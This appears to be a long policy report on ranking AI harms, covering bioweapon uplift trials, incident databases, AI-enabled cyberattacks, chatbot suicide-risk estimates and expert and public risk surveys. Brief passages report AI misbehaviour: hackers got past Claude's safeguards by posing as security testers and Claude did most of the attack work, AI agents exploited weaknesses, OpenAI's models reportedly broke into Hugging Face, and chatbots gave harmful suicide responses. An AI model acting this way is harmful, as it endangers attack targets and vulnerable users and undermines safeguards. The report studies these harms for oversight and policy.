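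By 2025 Anthropic was finding clearer effects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

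The trials of Claude 4 found notable uplift, which helped persuade Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. This is a rare case in which a trial with people changed a company's decision. But the groups were so small that one unusually able participant could shift the average a good deal. In an earlier trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

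In April 2026 Anthropic published two biology uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary of that document, *Section 2*, plans that people wrote with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan. Opus 4.6's worse result is probably due more to small samples than to the models, which is a reason to be cautious about the improvement with Mythos Preview too.

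*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk that Kimi K3 already posed. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, and Reflection acknowledges that the difference was not significant. Since nobody worked with the internet alone, the trial also can't show whether either model gives uplift over a search engine.

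### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices more thoroughly, one on computers and the other in a laboratory. Their results seem to conflict at first.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the computer-based trial, in which 57 people were given difficult biology questions and computer tasks. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both good and harmful purposes. Participants could use either several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

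The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The ratio of 4.16 seems to compare odds, as the percentage of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4. The trial was also only partly randomised. Ten participants, who had no scientific background, alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The other 47 mostly did one task each.

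The AI Security Institute found something similar when it asked people without scientific training to write an experimental protocol in virology. People with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 4.7 to 9, which is a success rate of about 34%, not 47%. The institute's trends report gives the odds ratio but not the two groups' success rates, so readers can't tell whether most people succeeded with the model's help or nearly all of them still failed.

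### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial produced a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

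The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the uplift was −1.4 percentage points. The calculation from the invented example gives a rough interval from −9 to 6 points, so the trial is compatible with models lowering novices' chance of success or almost doubling it.

Biosecurity experts still learned something from the trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both pairs of figures imply an uplift of at least 15 percentage points, which does not fit the results. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing them, according to a post by one of the people who ran the trial (METR, 2026).

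Some of the secondary results favoured the models. On one task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference close to statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had chosen in advance.

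| Trial | People | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 experts, students and novices | Internet | Quality of an attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Internet | Accuracy out of 10 | 0.88 higher for biologists, 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet | Quality of an acquisition plan | Notable uplift |
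| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Biology questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AI Security Institute | People without scientific training | Internet | Feasibility of a written protocol | 4.7 times the odds |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Kimi K3 | Quality of a written plan | Most scored zero in both groups |

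### Why success on paper may not carry over

The gap probably exists because laboratory work requires manual skill, which people learn by practice rather than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

People may also fail to get the knowledge they need from a model that has it. Experts write most biology tests in technical language, but a novice doesn't know which question to ask or when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same kinds of model, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

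The third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's conversations and notebooks for a task in which people had to choose the right materials before starting work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle.

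The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started with the right materials and the right method. If all 12 successes came from that group, the success rate for the manual work was about 41%, almost double the earlier figure. A model can choose the materials from text alone, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but measuring how much more would require running one.

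It's less clear whether using a model more would help. The AI Security Institute reported that novices who used a model more during its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the task they examined. Nobody assigned the amount of use at random, so the institute's finding may only mean that determined people both ask more questions and finish more tasks.

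Laboratory trials can also mislead in the other direction. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the equipment, obtain the materials and join the steps together without getting caught. But an attacker might also spend years on the project, or recruit somebody who already had the skills.

### What the trials mean for ranking the harms

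Persuasion researchers can directly measure the effect they worry about, a change in people's opinions, in tens of thousands of participants. Weapons researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they use a written plan or a harmless laboratory task, usually with a few dozen people, and then estimate how much a better result would raise the chance of an attack.

The evidence that models can persuade people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help people make weapons, but a government should not rank persuasion higher for that reason alone. A shift of a few points in one person's opinion is small, partly fades, and may not be harmful, whereas a successful biological attack could kill thousands of people. The best laboratory trial found no significant uplift, but it could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter, so a government should not rank weapons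 lower because of that result.

The trials can guide what a government studies next. Another experiment in which a chatbot argues with paid volunteers would add little, because the main uncertainty about persuasion is now how many people talk with persuasive chatbots in ordinary life. A government could learn more about that from surveys and companies' records. The size of the weapons uplift is still uncertain, so another trial there could change what a government believes.

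The largest gap concerns people who already have some training. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though not significantly. In June 2026 Anthropic said it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that its overall judgement of the model's weapons risk was much less clear than for earlier models. A laboratory trial with skilled teams would be the natural way to check. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for original research than for a known procedure.

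Large trials are less expensive than they might seem, but they are slow. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for one leading set of biology questions. It needed four people full-time for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR suggests running a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This could work for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but it would not work for an open model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

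## Harm recorded in the real world

Besides using tests and trials to see what a model could do, a government can learn what AI has already done to people from incident databases, companies' reports of misuse and data on how people use chatbots.

### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news stories, about events in which an AI system seems to have caused harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains it. Members of the public and experts send in the reports, and editors review them and give each new event a number. If a family sues over a death, the lawsuit is part of the same incident.

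The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies these incidents in its AI Incident Tracker. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident for 13 types of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". According to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, and one incident can count under several types. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

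The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that groups news articles about the same event and lists about 18,100 results. Its total is larger partly because it includes hazards, meaning harm that could have happened but didn't. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions of an incident include such hazards.

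Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether each OECD entry described harm that had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it. After removing duplicates, they had 6,129 incidents from the OECD and 2,872 from two other databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026.

### Counts by type

The tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

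| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Fraud probably accounts for most of the incidents in the top row. In an older version of the data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 329 of 426 malicious incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. But the AI Incident Database's own tally, which uses the same headings, puts fraud second, with 193 incidents, behind 253 in which a system lacked ability or reliability. The two tallies may cover different periods, but a government could still reach a different conclusion about the most common harm depending on which one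 it used.

These counts cover many kinds of AI, not only language models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. Others involve robots and vehicles, such as a robotaxi that floodwater swept away in Texas. A team that tests chatbots could have done nothing about most of these incidents, although some products, such as Grok, both chat and make images.

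The counts also depend on where the editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation form the largest group, with 27, followed by political influence, with 25. Fourteen of those 25 concern Kosovo, partly because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Without the Kosovo incidents, political influence would have ranked joint sixth instead of second.

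New incidents can also take time to appear. The roundup lists 11 incidents under AI agents and cybersecurity, but it leaves out several from late July because Atherton had not yet processed them.

### Weighting the incidents by severity

A simple count gives every incident the same weight. One of the 148 is a scam in which criminals used an AI image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. Another is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

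Giudici and colleagues accounted for severity in two ways, using the ten types of harm that the tracker rated at the time. Their severity score rises as more incidents get high ratings, and their concentration index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels.

| Type of harm | Severity score (direct harm) | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
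| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two columns rank the harms in nearly opposite orders. Environmental harm has the highest concentration because almost every incident has the same low rating for it. Identical ratings would give an index of about 0.462. A government that set its priorities by the concentration column would therefore start with a harm that hardly anyone had recorded. Giudici and colleagues suggest that categories with high concentration may deserve a closer look, but warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

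The severity score is more useful for setting priorities, though it mixes how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. Fraud dominates the counts, but financial harm ranks only fourth by severity. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 were rated 1 for direct financial harm, and only 10 were given the top rating of 5.

People disagree about these ratings too. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed at least as well with the reviewers' final, agreed ratings, but that is not a high standard. The gap between malicious content and environmental harm is probably real. The order of civil rights, privacy and financial harm could easily change with different reviewers.

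### What companies report

Developers can detect misuse that journalists never see, because they can search records of how people use their models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers got past Claude's protections by posing as a security company testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The campaign had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

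Atherton's list briefly describes other misuse. Google alleged that an operation called Outsider Enterprise had used Gemini to build fake websites for text-message scams. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

Reports like these are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but poor evidence of how common it is. A company can report only what it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish, so it may favour those it stopped. Nobody receives records from an open model that a criminal runs on his own computer, so a fall in reported misuse might just mean that criminals had switched to open models.

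Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Companies with shares on US markets must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so the researchers also compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes.

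In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already mentioned that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards. A harm that costs a company nothing may never appear in its filings, even if it affects a whole country.

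### The cyberattacks of 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security teams originally developed such software to test their own defences. Attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. They reportedly used one of these tools, Artex, to attack the European Commission in October.

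The agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The agents had the advantages of speed, low cost and persistence, and could find a forgotten password or key in minutes. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of attacks people can attempt more than the difficulty of the attacks they can carry out. This fits the NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

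Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had written in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both statements can be true, because the attacks in the later warning exploited old weaknesses. But a "marked rise" is hard to compare with other harms without the number of attacks before and after.

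Two days after the NCSC's warning, an attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that the attack's speed and nature "suggested it was enabled by AI tools" and that investigations were continuing.

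The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a parliamentary committee a similar account, then went further, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the department, told the House of Commons that his department believed the same. By December 1, officials had not said whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and they had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment. The department had found no evidence that customer data was lost.

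Canada made a similar statement about its own networks on November 30. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), from a small IT news site, noted that neither government had published its evidence. Speed is a reasonable clue that attackers used AI, but hackers also automate attacks with ordinary software. The British attack is therefore stronger evidence that officials now expect AI in serious attacks than of how much difference AI made in this one.

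### Sexual images and deaths linked to chatbots

Twelve of Atherton's 148 incidents involve sexual images or blackmail. Pupils in Texas and Tasmania reportedly made naked images of their classmates. A New Jersey man allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography, and a Pennsylvania man allegedly used Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

The number of victims is much higher than the number of incidents, because the hundreds of albums count as one incident. Many victims may not know that the images exist, and others will not want to tell a reporter. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, consider sexual deepfakes common enough for population surveys to detect. A survey would give a much better estimate of the number of victims than a collection of news stories.

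Between 2024 and 2026 the media reported several suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Some families sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot service, agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. In 2025 someone reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a stabbing that injured three pupils at a Finnish school.

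It is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused any single death. A transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged someone to attempt suicide, but not whether that person would have lived without it. Cases where a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline don't make the news, so a collection of reported deaths can't show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

### How many people are exposed

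In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by that December, so that would be almost 1.3 million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues collected several American surveys on related uses. In December 2025, 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. In another survey, 35% of adults under 50 used AI at least once a week for mental health support. Among teenagers, 12% used AI companions for emotional support. The AI Security Institute has observed that people increasingly use AI to research political issues.

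Most of these conversations are presumably harmless, and many will be helpful. But the figures show how many people a fault could reach, which no incident database does. If a new version of a chatbot gave worse advice about suicide, more than a million people could receive that advice within a week.

Mengesha and colleagues used such figures to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who bring up suicide or self-harm:

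1. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week and assumed that 0.15% of them had such a conversation.
2. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's own tests, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
3. They multiplied the two for each month and added up the months.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
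| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.6 |

According to the estimate, each conversation became safer, but the total number of bad responses still rose because so many more people were using chatbots. The first row alone could therefore give the mistaken impression that chatbots had become more dangerous.

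OpenAI's percentages come from deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals in the table are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be wrong for the companion services that teenagers like. The trend is more reliable than the totals, though still uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assigned a 59% probability to use having grown while harm per use fell, 10% to both having grown, and 32% to no clear answer.

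### Three rankings from the same incidents

Nobody has the figures to rank every category of harm in all three ways, so the numbers in this example are invented.

| Harm | Incidents | Severity of each | Total severity | Uses (millions) | Severity per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 300 | 2 | 600 | 600 | 1 |
| Wrong medical advice | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 20 | 40 | 800 | 200 | 4 |

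Scams rank first by number of incidents, medical advice by total severity, and self-harm by severity per use. A health ministry deciding how many doctors or crisis workers it needs should look at total severity. Severity per use is more relevant to someone testing a model, because a test doesn't measure how many people use it. But a testing programme with few staff should also consider how many people will use the model.

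For deliberate harms, it is often impossible to calculate the rate of harm per attempt, because criminals do not report how many scams they attempt and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether this rate was rising or falling.

Media attention can distort trends in a similar way. The number of incidents in the news has grown, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could fall even if AI were not getting safer, for example if the press published many more articles about company profits.

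### Harms that never become incidents

News coverage is skewed towards sudden, dramatic events, especially those reported in English. A wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match makes a good story because it has a victim, a date and an obvious mistake. Atherton's list includes two such arrests.

Bias spread across many small decisions has none of these. With the small scoring gap that An and colleagues found, Black men would have lost 14,000 successful applications in every million, but each applicant would have received an ordinary rejection. Even if a journalist discovered the pattern, all 14,000 rejections would probably count as one incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its severity scale does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The 243 incidents under discrimination and toxicity are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows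 how far below the true number they are.

Catastrophes are missing from the databases for a different reason. If no one has carried out a biological attack with a chatbot's help in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is good news, but it proves little. Suppose such attacks happened at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in four years would be:

**Chance of no attacks = e^(−4r)**

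This chance falls below 5% only if *r* is greater than about 0.75. Four years without an attack are therefore strong evidence only against rates of at least three attacks every four years. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 in this way would take about 15,000 years without an attack. The calculation also assumes the risk stays the same each year, but today's models contain far more biological knowledge than those of 2022.

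## What experts and the public rank highest

Records of past incidents help little in judging disasters that have never happened, so governments also ask people for their opinions. Surveys can show which risks people consider worst, while forecasts give probabilities or dates that someone can eventually check.

### Which risks experts consider worst

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers.

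Some experts received a direct invitation, colleagues nominated others, and some volunteered. Of the 826 people invited or nominated, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Every participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

The MIT repository lists 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech defines the top level, "catastrophic", as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. They also chose the three risks that worried them most from all 24.

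| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic measures | Experts with it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive race to build AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Outside the top five |
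| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% | Outside the top five |

The five highest severity scores are within 0.05 points of one another, so their order means very little. In the last two rows, false information has the higher average severity, but AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, has the higher chance of catastrophe. Experts presumably expect false information to do a fair amount of damage whatever happens, and think an AI system with its own goals might do almost none or a great deal. A government that mainly wants to prevent disasters would put loss of control first, but one that wants to reduce average harm might not.

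Toxic content and discrimination are not in the top five for severity or for concern. But several risks that did rank highly, such as concentration of power, cannot be found by testing a model. With pragmatic measures in place, environmental harm had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance. These risks are matters for energy, tax and competition policy.

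The ranking is also not a list of what governments should do first, because the experts gave governments and regulators a high share of responsibility for nearly every risk, and nobody asked them how easy each risk would be to reduce. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Expert Survey*, asking 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on importance and on how feasible progress would be. According to the abstract, tests of models' abilities with weapons, hacking and deception were among the most promising areas. But the list was of safety and security research, so this is weak evidence that such tests should come before an audit of hiring software.

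### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the American public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports all three groups' answers from May and June 2026.

Experts gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon were tied below these.

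The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly, and at 1% and 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at most tasks by 2030.

The size of the disaster probably affects which cause people should worry about most. A faulty control system in a power grid could kill 50 people, but it is hard to see how it could kill 800 million, whereas an engineered pandemic might. A government that asked only about the smaller disaster could therefore put too little effort into the risk from biological weapons.

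The institute studied biological risk in more detail in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters. The specialists came from top molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year.

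That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. If the experts are right, testing a model's safeguards could be about as valuable as testing its knowledge.

### AI researchers and the public

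*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, selected for having published at six leading conferences and journals rather than for specialising in AI risk. More than half thought that each of six scenarios deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worse inequality. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

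In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, using some questions from earlier polls of the British public. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam writes that the survey suggests they are not. This doesn't have to contradict the older survey, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

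Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril* gives some of the London team's figures. Among researchers, 77% thought AI made misinformation worse and 65% were troubled by companies using personal data without consent. Among the British public, the figures were 68% and 71%, so the two groups ranked these concerns in opposite order, though the differences were small. They differed far more about AI as a whole, with 54% of researchers but only 13% of the public expecting more benefits than risks.

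The British public is more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general, but the American public on the forecasting panel was less likely than experts to expect a major disaster. This comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different countries and many of the panel's public members were unusually keen volunteers from earlier research. The pattern is consistent with the experiments on headlines about extinction, in which British and American readers rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

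| Who answered | Question | What came highest |
|---|---|---|
| 272 AI risk experts, 2025 | Average severity by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities, the race to build AI, and weapons and cyberattacks |
| The same experts | Three greatest concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks, then concentration of power |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2026 | Likeliest source of a major harm event | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks |
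| 53 safety and security specialists, 2025 | Most promising technical research | Areas including tests for weapons, hacking and deception |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Scenarios that deserve concern | Six scenarios, including false information and inequality |
| 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 | Misinformation or use of personal data | Misinformation |
| British public | Misinformation or use of personal data | Use of personal data |

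Cyberattacks rank high in the first four rows of the table, which cover severe harm and research on preventing it. False information worries both specialists and the public. The rankings are otherwise hard to combine because each group chose from a different list.

### How the question shapes the answer

Small probabilities are difficult to estimate, and a question's wording can affect the answers more than the respondents' knowledge does. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of "1 in" some number. Unsure respondents may write 5% because it seems small.

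The wording of a question affects experts' answers too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. The two questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar disaster was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The slightly different wording and improvements in AI since then may explain some of the gap, but people who go to an event about extinction are probably also more worried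 about it than most. The 272 experts in the MIT and Queensland study may have the same bias, since some volunteered and all rated the risks they specialised in.

The way researchers combine the answers can also make a risk look larger. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 10.8%. The MIT and Queensland researchers used means. Their best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a few very worried experts could have pushed some of those 18 above 10%.

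Their definition of a catastrophe is also broad. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be well over $100 billion. AI would be responsible for only part of that, but an expert who added up losses this way could expect them to meet the definition of a catastrophe even if nobody died.

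This may help explain why the two groups' estimates are so far apart. The forecasting panel's experts thought that if a major harm event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62%, that implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The other experts gave 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. I think the order of the risks in that study is more informative than the percentages.

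Survey answers also go out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that closed on July 15, 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Some of the questions were about loss of control, and respondents might answer them differently now.

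### Forecasts that have met the facts

Forecasters have often underestimated what AI models would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

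In biology, most participants in the institute's epidemic study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for one hacking test was 20 percentage points too low, although forecasts for very hard mathematics and AI research tasks were about right.

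Forecasters made the opposite mistake when predicting how much models would help people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
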